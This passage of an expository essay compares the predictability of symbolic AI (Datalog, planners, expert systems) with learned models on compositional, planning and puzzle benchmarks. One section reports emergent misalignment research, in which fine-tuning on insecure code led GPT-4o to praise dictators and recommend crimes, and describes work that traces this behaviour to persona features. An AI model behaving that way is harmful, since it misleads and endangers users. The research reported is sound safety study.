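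*What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989) uses the same rule to introduce Datalog, a language for querying databases. Datalog is useful for studying what simple if–then rules guarantee, because it leaves out almost everything else. Its facts contain no variables, and every variable in a rule's conclusion must also appear in the rule's conditions. It has no way to build new names, such as "the father of Ada". None of the eight systems used Datalog, but inheritance without exceptions, as in the canary network, fits within these limits.

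### Why the order of simple rules does not matter

Consider two rules about ancestors:

1. If X is a parent of Y, then X is an ancestor of Y.
2. If X is a parent of Y and Y is an ancestor of Z, then X is an ancestor of Z.

The starting facts are that Ada is a parent of Ben, Ben of Cleo, and Cleo of Dan. For any set of facts S, let T(S) be S together with every fact that one application of a rule to S produces. The engine applies T again and again:

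| Round | New facts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The three parent facts | 3 |
| 1 | Ada is an ancestor of Ben, Ben of Cleo, and Cleo of Dan | 6 |
| 2 | Ada is an ancestor of Cleo, and Ben of Dan | 8 |
| 3 | Ada is an ancestor of Dan | 9 |
| 4 | None | 9 |

After the third round, T leaves S unchanged (T(S) = S), so S is a fixed point. It is the least fixed point because every other fixed point that includes the starting facts also includes these nine facts.

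The engine was certain to stop because four names allow only 16 possible parent facts and 16 possible ancestor facts, and every round except the last adds at least one new fact. Ceri and colleagues report that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input if there is a limit on how many things one fact can relate.

The final set does not depend on the order in which the engine applies the rules. Suppose two engines start with the same rules and facts but apply the rules in different orders, each continuing until it can add nothing more. The first engine's first conclusion came from a rule and some of the starting facts. The second engine must have reached that conclusion too, or it would still have something to add. The same reasoning applies to each later conclusion in turn, since it came from facts that the second engine also has. The second engine therefore has everything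 the first has. The argument also works in reverse, so the two sets are identical.

Adding facts never removes a conclusion, because every chain of reasoning that worked before still works. This makes the program much easier to predict. Anyone who finds one chain leading from Ada to Dan knows that the program will conclude that Ada is an ancestor of Dan, even if the knowledge base holds millions of other facts.

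The nine facts are also exactly the ones that follow from the starting facts and rules. Apt and van Emden showed in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming* that the least fixed point is the "least model", which contains only what is true in every situation that fits the facts and rules. The procedure is therefore sound and complete, as Ceri and colleagues state in a theorem about Datalog.

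### Why names do not matter

Renaming invariance also has a proof. Database researchers call the property genericity, and Surinx, Van den Bussche and Virtema (2019), in *Fully Generic Queries*, state it as

Q(f(I)) = f(Q(I)),

where I is a database, Q is a query and f is a renaming. Renaming everything and then running the query gives the same result as running the query and then renaming its answer.

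To prove this for the ancestor rules, let f give each person a new name, with no two people sharing one. Suppose rule 2 applies when X is Ben, Y is Cleo and Z is Dan. After the renaming, the same facts are present under new names, so the rule applies when X is f(Ben), Y is f(Cleo) and Z is f(Dan). Its conclusion is the old conclusion with the names changed. Each round therefore adds the renamed version of every fact it added before the renaming. It cannot add anything else, because reversing the renaming would turn any extra fact into one that the original round should have added but did not. Since this is true of every round, the final set is the original final set with the names changed.

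These are the steps that lead to the last of the nine facts, before and after a renaming:

| Rule | Original conclusion | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleo is an ancestor of Dan | P8 is an ancestor of P21 |
| 2 | Ben is an ancestor of Dan | P3 is an ancestor of P21 |
| 2 | Ada is an ancestor of Dan | P17 is an ancestor of P21 |

A developer who has tested the rules on Ada's family therefore knows the result for every family with the same structure. The developer can also replace the words "parent" and "ancestor", as long as the rules and the facts use the same new words.

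The proof requires different people to keep different names. Surinx and colleagues illustrate this with a query that finds what two lists have in common. If one list contains only 1 and the other only 2, the query returns nothing, but renaming both numbers to 1 creates a match. Similarly, if Ada has a son called Ben, and an unrelated Ben has a daughter called Eve, a program that stores both men under the symbol "Ben" will infer that Ada is Eve's ancestor.

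The engine must also ignore everything about a name except whether it matches another name. A query that compares numbers by size violates this condition, so its results stay the same only under renamings that preserve the order of the numbers. An engine that broke ties alphabetically would also violate it.

### When order matters

The proof of order independence assumes that the engine tries everything and that its conclusions stay in memory. Many practical systems violate at least one of these assumptions.

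Prolog, a programming language based on backward chaining, tries rules in the order they appear in the program and checks each rule's conditions from left to right. Suppose a programmer puts rule 2 first and swaps its conditions, so that it reads "X is an ancestor of Z if Y is an ancestor of Z and X is a parent of Y". When a user asks for Dan's ancestors, Prolog begins by looking for Dan's ancestors, which leads it back to the same rule, so it never answers. Ceri and colleagues demonstrate this failure with a program that finds cousins of the same generation. The reordered rules are logically equivalent to the originals, and forward chaining would still produce the same facts from them.

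R1 and other production systems could delete facts as well as add them. Suppose two modules each need a power supply, but only one power supply is available. A rule installs the power supply in any module that needs one and removes it from the stock. Whichever module the engine processes first gets the power supply, so there are two possible results. The proof fails because the second engine may no longer have the facts that the first one used. In R1, the method of choosing between competing rules determined the result.

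A system's behaviour can be predictable even when its rules delete things. SID's rules constantly removed gates, but the order of the replacements could not affect the chip's function as long as each one preserved what the circuit computed.

### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

Default rules, such as the rule that birds can fly, break the guarantee that adding facts never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls such reasoning defeasible and gives medical diagnosis as an example. A person can predict an ordinary conclusion by finding one chain of reasoning that leads to it, but to predict a default conclusion, they must also rule out everything that could block it.

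The Nixon diamond can keep an engine from reaching a fixed point. Under one rule, Nixon is a pacifist unless something shows that he is not. Under the other, he is not a pacifist unless something shows that he is. Suppose the engine recomputes its conclusions in each round by applying the rules to the conclusions of the round before. At the start nothing blocks either rule, so the engine draws both conclusions. In the next round each conclusion blocks the other rule, so it draws neither. It then draws both again, and alternates forever.

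There are still two fixed points, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. Neither set contains the other, so there is no least fixed point to serve as the answer.

### Questions that may never get an answer

First-order logic, the standard language of modern logic, has far fewer restrictions than Datalog. People can freely combine "not", "or", "for every" and "there is", and build new names such as "the father of X". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can determine, in a finite number of steps for every case, whether a conclusion follows from premises in this language. The problem is therefore undecidable, like subsumption in KL-ONE.

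For any computer program, people can write premises in first-order logic that describe its operation step by step, so that "the program stops" follows from them exactly when the program stops. A procedure that could answer every question in first-order logic could therefore determine whether any program stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do that.

Some procedures find a proof of every conclusion that follows from the system's facts and rules. But if a conclusion does not follow, they may run forever, and a user who has waited an hour cannot tell whether waiting longer would help. For example, an engine trying to prove that Ada is a horse could keep applying the rule that every person's father is a person, deriving facts about Ada's ancestors forever. Ilievski and colleagues name undecidability and the high complexity of inference as limits on how well logic-based systems can handle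 new combinations of familiar parts.

The Logic Theorist worked in propositional logic, where a program can test any statement by trying every combination of true and false. A theorem with three variables has only eight combinations. Undecidability therefore does not explain the Logic Theorist's failures. Newell recalls that a program by the logician Hao Wang performed much better because it used results from mathematical logic. AI researchers replied that they wanted to find out how people solve such problems. Much of the uncertainty about whether the Logic Theorist would find a proof thus came from its builders' decision to study heuristics.

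### Combinatorial explosion

Even if a search is certain to end, its b^d possibilities (b choices at each of d steps) may take too long to check. This is how long a computer that checks a million possibilities per second would need:

| Steps | 10 choices per step | 3 choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 second | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 9 | 17 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| 12 | 12 days | 0.5 seconds |
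| 15 | 32 years | 14 seconds |

With ten choices per step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time. A heuristic that cuts the ten choices to three helps much more.

These figures also show why reading a heuristic does not reveal how long a search will take, because a small error in estimating the choices per step compounds with every step. Suppose someone estimates that a heuristic leaves three choices per step, but it actually leaves four. A 15-step search then takes 18 minutes instead of 14 seconds, about 75 times as long.

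The applied mathematician James Lighthill made this problem central to his criticism of AI. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, had asked him for an outsider's view, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), he wrote that most people in AI admitted to being disappointed by the previous 25 years. He singled out one general cause, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He observed that in theorem proving, the explosion quickly cancelled out the benefits of faster computers.

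Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. He praised DENDRAL as an excellent example, but he considered this dependence on human knowledge a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, which had promised general methods. According to an overview published with the report, Lighthill's findings caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

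John McCarthy replied to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "the usual meaning of heuristic is a device for reducing this explosion". He conceded that some of them had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving. He also thought Lighthill had overlooked how hard it is to represent knowledge in a program, a problem that much AI research was studying. But he too criticised general methods, naming GPS as one of several schemes whose inventors each believed their own could handle any kind of problem solving, and published predictions on that basis that did not come true.

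McCarthy was right that the combinatorial explosion was not a new discovery, and the Logic Theorist's builders had already designed heuristics to deal with it. But his reply does not make it easier to predict how much computation a search will need. Lighthill's point about knowledge has also held up well, since DENDRAL, MYCIN and R1 all depended on specialist rules. His pessimism about what such knowledge could achieve looks less justified, because R1 was configuring computers in a factory within a decade of his report.

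Newell explains why knowledge can make the amount of computation a program needs more predictable. He distinguishes searching through possible solutions, where the number of combinations can explode, from searching a memory organised for fast retrieval. R1 mostly did the second kind of search, so its running time was usually proportional to the size of the order. Newell adds that heuristic search kept reappearing in knowledge-based programs, except where the problems were extremely easy relative to the knowledge people had put in.

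### Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?

All these guarantees concern what a program does with its symbols, and they would hold even if the symbols referred to nothing. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976; not the John McDermott who built R1) warned that researchers were misleading themselves about this by giving parts of programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" (quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023, by way of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell). He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it performed some part of understanding.

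He applied the same test to GPS. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes his view that the program's name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction", and that its inventors should have called it the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

This test is fair because renaming the loop G0034 throughout does not change what the program does, so any intelligence that seems to disappear with the old name came from the reader. Suggestive names also lead to bad predictions. A person who reads "patient" and "male" in MYCIN's records expects the program to reject a sample of amniotic fluid, but it did not.

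People need meaningful names to maintain a system's rules and check whether they are true, even though the names don't affect which conclusions follow from the rules. Nobody could maintain thousands of rules about G0034 and G0035, and a physician can tell whether a rule about gram-negative organisms is correct only because its symbols have meaningful names.

Adding rules can partly justify the names a program uses. The family program treated companies as people because its only rule about parents fitted both. With added rules that parents are living things and companies are not, it could detect the conflict. Each further rule excludes more wrong interpretations. Cyc's builders pursued this strategy on a huge scale. It is compatible with McDermott's objection, since he asked only for evidence that a program's labels were justified.

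### Does skill consist of rules?

From the mid-1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more fundamental objection, arguing that expert skill does not consist of following rules. Beginners follow rules, but experienced people see at once what matters in a situation, drawing on their bodies, their habits and their involvement in the world. Anyone who uses a rule also has to judge whether it applies. If that judgement requires another rule, the second rule requires a third, and so on without end.

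Seymour Papert of MIT responded with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). A chess program from MIT had beaten Dreyfus in 1967.

The best reply is that a program does not have to reach an answer the way an expert does. DENDRAL's generator listed every possible molecule, which no chemist would do, and MYCIN chose drugs about as well as specialists by applying a few hundred rules. The endless series of rules does not arise in these programs either, because the engine only checks whether the symbols match and does not judge whether a rule applies.

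This reply refutes the claim that rules can never produce expert performance. But matching symbols also makes the programs brittle, because a rule can match when an expert would see that it is irrelevant. R1's history supports Dreyfus here, since the experts recognised exceptions in its output that they had not been able to list beforehand. A person can therefore predict exactly what a rule will do in a given case without being able to predict when it will depart from expert judgement.

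### How much could people foresee?

Symbolic systems' reputation for predictability can rest on the strong claim that people could foresee how these programs would behave on new inputs. It can also rest on a weaker claim, that people could foresee whether the conclusions would be valid and which inputs the rules covered, but often not whether the program would succeed or how long it would take.

Predicting a program's behaviour is most useful when it takes less work than running the program. The formula for the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi meets this standard because it replaces a long run with a short calculation. Simulating the Logic Theorist by hand does not, and neither does tracing an error in R1 after it has happened. For most of the eight cases, nobody had a shortcut for predicting both whether the program would succeed and how much computation it would need. The strong claim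 is therefore false in general, though it is true of a few well-understood tasks, including inheritance in a simple tree.

The weak claim fits the Logic Theorist, GPS, DENDRAL and simple semantic networks well. It also fits SID if "valid" means only that the finished circuit computes what the designer's drawing specified, and MYCIN if "valid" means that a conclusion follows from the rules, whether or not the diagnosis is right. It does not fit Eurisko, which could change its own rules. It fits R1 only partly, because the gaps in its coverage were so hard to find. Cyc had too many assertions for anyone to survey.

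The weak claim is therefore reliable only if the rules stay fixed while the program runs and are few enough for a person to read. The program must also never withdraw a conclusion, or every change must preserve the property that people want to predict. Designers can often meet these conditions by restricting the language, as the developers of description logics did, but the system can then express less of what its users know.

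## How learned systems compare

A neural network's parameters usually stay fixed while it runs, but nobody can read them as rules. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters. To predict how such a system will handle a new input, people must rely on tests, knowledge of its training, or measurements of its internal activity.

For decades the main dispute was whether neural networks could recombine familiar parts as reliably as rules with variables do. The best recent models often can, but their results still depend on details that don't affect most symbolic systems, such as the names of the symbols.

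### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that thinking must work on structured symbols. They were responding to new enthusiasm for connectionist networks, in which simple units add up signals from other units, each signal multiplied by an adjustable weight.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the fact that people who know a language have abilities that come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John", but a tourist with a phrase book could easily learn one sentence without the other.

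Symbols with parts explain well why someone who understands one sentence can also understand related ones. If a speaker has a rule that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then the verb "loves" and the noun phrases "John" and "the girl" give four sentences, and anyone who knows the rule and the words can form them all. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of thoughts, even those of animals. They were prepared to bet that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

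A network might use one unit for "John as the lover" and an unrelated unit for "John as the loved one". It could then represent a sentence in which John loves someone but not one in which someone loves John, or the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be built to imitate a symbol system, but argued that the symbols would then explain the systematicity and the network would only implement them.

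One weakness of the argument is that people can also write a phrase book as production rules, with a separate rule for each sentence. Such a program works on symbols but isn't systematic, because systematicity comes from rules with variables. The question is therefore whether networks can do what variables do.

### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky replied that a network can contain the parts of a thought without having a separate unit for each. His paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes a way to do this, called the tensor product, which represents both the parts of a structure (the "fillers") and their positions in it (the "roles") as lists of numbers.

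For example, let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). To put a filler in a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role:

- John as lover gives 1, 1, 2, 2.
- The girl as loved one gives 3, −3, 1, −1.

Adding the two lists gives 4, −2, 3, 1, which represents "John loves the girl" (leaving out the verb). "The girl loves John" gives 4, 2, 3, −1, so the network can tell the two apart.

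It can also recover the parts. To find the lover in the first sentence, it multiplies each pair of numbers by the role (1, 1), adds the two products, and halves the sum. The pair 4, −2 gives 1 and the pair 3, 1 gives 2, which is John. All four units help represent John, and no single unit represents him by itself. The same procedure works for any filler in either role.

The tensor product shows that networks can represent structure. But in this example a person chose the roles and the method of combining them, much as a programmer chooses rules. Only experiments can settle whether a network trained on examples will learn anything similar.

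### SCAN: learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2017) designed an experiment called SCAN, in which they trained networks to translate simple commands into actions. For instance, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. A grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands.

A person could write an interpreter for SCAN in a few rules. One rule would be that "x twice" means doing x and then doing x again. If somebody added the verb "dax", the interpreter could carry out "dax twice" immediately.

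Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks then in common use, which read a command one word at a time. They left different kinds of commands out of the training data and tested the networks on those:

| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
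| Every combination containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks were trained many times on "jump" alone, and on "run twice", "walk twice" and many similar commands, but they could not translate "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the translations of other training commands, such as "walk left", where it is combined with other actions.

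The networks' mistakes were also hard to predict from the SCAN grammar. One network that had nearly mastered "turn left" could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Accuracy on other combinations with "jump" rose gradually with more examples, from 38.3% after eight different combinations to 88.4% after 32. A rule with a variable would have covered all the combinations at once. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, which is a reason for caution about both high and low scores.

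### A network that practised being systematic

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported a very different result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a small standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and changed how they trained it.

The network was trained on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, rather than on a single language. In each task it received a few examples and then had to interpret new instructions that combined the same words. Because the meanings of words changed from task to task, memorising them didn't help, and the network had to learn to work out meanings from the examples and combine them.

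Lake and Baroni gave 25 people and the network the same test, with 14 examples in an invented language and 10 new instructions. People gave the answer the grammar required in 80.7% of cases. The network did so in 82.4% of cases when it sampled answers according to the probabilities it assigned them, and in every case when it always gave its most probable answer. The network's figures are from the most systematic of ten training runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn had largely taken human systematicity for granted, so people's mistakes are relevant to their original argument.

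A variant of the method also solved SCAN's hardest test for new words. The researchers kept swapping word meanings during training. Its error rate on new combinations with "jump" was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same type of network with ordinary training.

This is strong evidence that standard networks can become systematic without built-in symbols. But the network failed every time on SCAN commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles those the network was trained on. Predicting where such a network will be systematic therefore requires knowledge of its training tasks, whereas a symbolic interpreter's coverage follows from its rules.

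### STRIPS and the language of planning

Today's large language models have learned from far more varied data than SCAN, and researchers can compare them directly with symbolic programs on planning tasks. The format of these tasks goes back to STRIPS, a planning program developed at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970.

STRIPS describes each operator with three lists. This is an operator for driving a truck T from city A to city B:

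| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Conditions | T is in A; a road connects A and B |
| Deletions | T is in A |
| Additions | T is in B |

Any fact the operator does not delete stays true. If a package is in the truck before the drive, it is still there afterwards, and nobody has to write a separate rule for this.

Suppose a truck is in Paris with a package beside it, and the goal is to have the package in London. A valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Finding a plan may take a long search, but checking one is easy. A program tests each step's conditions in order, updating the facts after each step, then checks whether the goal is true.

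The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning researchers now use as their standard, describes actions in much the same way.

### Language models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave language models and symbolic planners the same PDDL tasks. They used eight task types from a 2023 planning competition, including stacking blocks, running an elevator and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They generated 45 new tasks of each type so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training. Each model had one attempt per task and could not use other software. The program VAL checked every plan.

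The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string and ran the models again. A planner that uses names only to tell things apart must get the same results either way, by the proof of renaming invariance.

| System | Tasks solved with normal names (of 360) | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic planners** | | |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
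| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| **Language models** | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks with normal names than any of the planners, two of which had won sections of the 2023 competition. When the names were random, it solved slightly fewer than the planner Scorpion Maidu, while GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks than before and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths fewer. Models from three years before Gemini 3.1 Pro could not solve any tasks.

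Random names didn't always lower a model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of the 45 truck-delivery tasks with normal names and 34 with random ones. Some of the difference may be chance, since each model had only one attempt. Even so, a user who knows how a model did on a task can't be sure how it will do on the same task with different names.

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight types of disguised task from their structure alone. For example, it identified Sokoban from the way boxes moved on a grid. It may therefore have been recalling strategies from its training.

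However, the results for each type suggest that recall is not the main explanation. Random names reduced the model's total from 104 to 97 on the four task types it recognised, and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised. Both groups fell by seven tasks, so recognising a task did not visibly reduce the loss.

The totals combine very different results on different types of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the tasks about serving sandwiches to children, while the best planner solved 31. On the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the planner solved 34. The researchers noticed that language models did especially well when a plan repeated the same pattern of actions. This helps predict their performance, but it is much vaguer than a guarantee such as Ernst's conditions for GPS.

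The planners' plans are guaranteed to be valid, whereas a language model can produce a plan that doesn't work, and in this study the plan validator VAL had to discard such plans. But the planner Scorpion Maidu failed to solve 126 tasks within the limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

The planners also used far less time and energy than the models. They ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. The study accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues write that symbolic planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

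### The Tower of Hanoi again

GPS solved the Tower of Hanoi by a method that lets a person work out in advance whether it will succeed and how many moves it will take. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used the same puzzle to test language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models had to list every move. They solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed when the researchers added more disks.

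Language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random. Some critics blamed this for the errors in long lists of moves, so the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 without the randomness. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks. With randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that a model could know how to solve the puzzle and still fail the test because it couldn't write out the whole solution. The solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, the list would take about 330,000 tokens, more than many models can produce in one answer. Several models were very accurate on 15 disks when they could instead write a short program that prints the moves. These tests were preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models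 had probably seen many times.

The reply is convincing for 15 disks but not for eight, which take only 255 moves. A different explanation fits better there. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, point out that if a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of solving the whole puzzle with n disks is roughly

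p^(2^n − 1).

If p is 0.999, so that the model makes one mistake in a thousand moves, the results are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1 is equally reliable at every move in the Tower of Hanoi, but its success rate falls steeply because each added disk doubles the number of moves. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks corresponds to about one mistake in 150 moves. At that rate it would solve only about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, which is close to the observed collapse.

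An abrupt fall in accuracy as puzzles grow does not necessarily mean that a model relies on fragile rules of thumb, though it is commonly interpreted that way. Utsho and colleagues found such falls when they tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They concluded that the models rely on fragile rules of thumb because they had assumed that a system which really follows an algorithm would decline gradually. But by their own formula, a system that follows the right algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake would also fail abruptly on the Tower of Hanoi.

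Slips cannot explain every failure, though. Shojaee and colleagues also saw models fail on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. A model that averages one mistake per 150 moves would get through 11 moves without a mistake 93% of the time, so the models must have had trouble finding the right moves in that puzzle.

Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the number of disks at which a model fails has probably changed. In the comparison with symbolic planners, GPT-5 had already produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps, which is longer than the solution for ten disks. People can derive GPS's limit from the puzzle, but they have to measure the limit of each learned model.

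### Insecure code and praise for dictators

Training can also change a model's behaviour in areas that the training data don't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a model trained on 6,000 such examples begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

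In a control experiment, the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a course on computer security, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The misbehaviour therefore depended on whether there was an innocent reason for writing the flawed code, not just on the flaws themselves.

In a rule-based system, new rules about code can change a conclusion about dictators only if a chain of rules connects the two. Such a connection could surprise R1's maintainers, but they could trace it afterwards. The fine-tuned model contains no record of rules to trace, and a person who read all 6,000 code examples would find nothing about dictators.

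Researchers have instead looked for causes in the network's internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks that activity into separate patterns, or features. Several of the features that changed corresponded to unpleasant characters, or personas. One "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and the researchers could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

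So the behaviour is partly predictable, but by measurement rather than by reasoning from rules, and only after someone has discovered the effect and found the feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They could make a normal model give harmful answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature, and could bring a misbehaving model almost back to normal by adjusting its features. This shows that the features help cause the behaviour.

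The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible origin for the features, but the evidence for this is weaker because the researchers did not train a model without the stories to see whether the effect would disappear.

There are two main explanations for why narrow training has such broad effects. One is that the model treats the bad code as evidence about the kind of character who would write it, and then behaves like that character everywhere. The other is that some of the parameter changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

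*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested both explanations on one open model. Harmful data from four unrelated subjects acted on the same small set of internal patterns, which existed before the fine-tuning. Even the first training step pushed the model towards broad misbehaviour, and the size of the push depended on the apparent intent behind the data. The role of intent fits the first explanation better, though results from a single model can't settle the matter. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the model shifts towards darker characters and that its general ability to represent characters also breaks down.

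### Letting a symbolic program check the answers

People don't need to predict how a learned system will find an answer if a reliable program can check the answer afterwards. VAL checked plans in this way. The same approach works for mathematical proofs written entirely in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, because a small program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from the previous ones.

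Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The combination is therefore sound even though the model is not, as long as the checker is correct. Because the checker is small, people can verify it thoroughly.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean that included 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof is too long for anyone to read line by line, but nobody has to because Lean checks it. The Logic Theorist divided the work similarly, but its search relied on hand-written heuristics and it proved 38 short theorems.

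A month later the company applied the method to everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. According to a report by the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the method worked as follows:

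1. The researchers automatically turned each existing test into a formal statement that the program never crashes, whatever the input.
2. Claude tried to prove this statement for the compiled program, the version that a processor actually runs.
3. When the program had a bug, the proof could not succeed. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared corrections.
4. The Rocq proof checker tested the finished proofs.

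The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. They cover every input of up to 64 megabytes. An input of that size has more than 500 million bits, too many to test every combination, so only a proof can give the assurance that exhaustive testing gave for SID's small groups of gates.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies only to 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If the real processor behaves differently from the model, the proof may not hold. A library could also pass while returning wrong answers, since most of the proofs cover crashes and memory errors, not whether the results are correct.

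People still have to state what a program should do, and a checker can't verify that they have stated the right thing. They can specify a processor's instructions or the format of a compressed file exactly. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could check a language model's statements about everyday life in a similar way, but Cyc would depend on millions of common-sense assertions that are true only by default.
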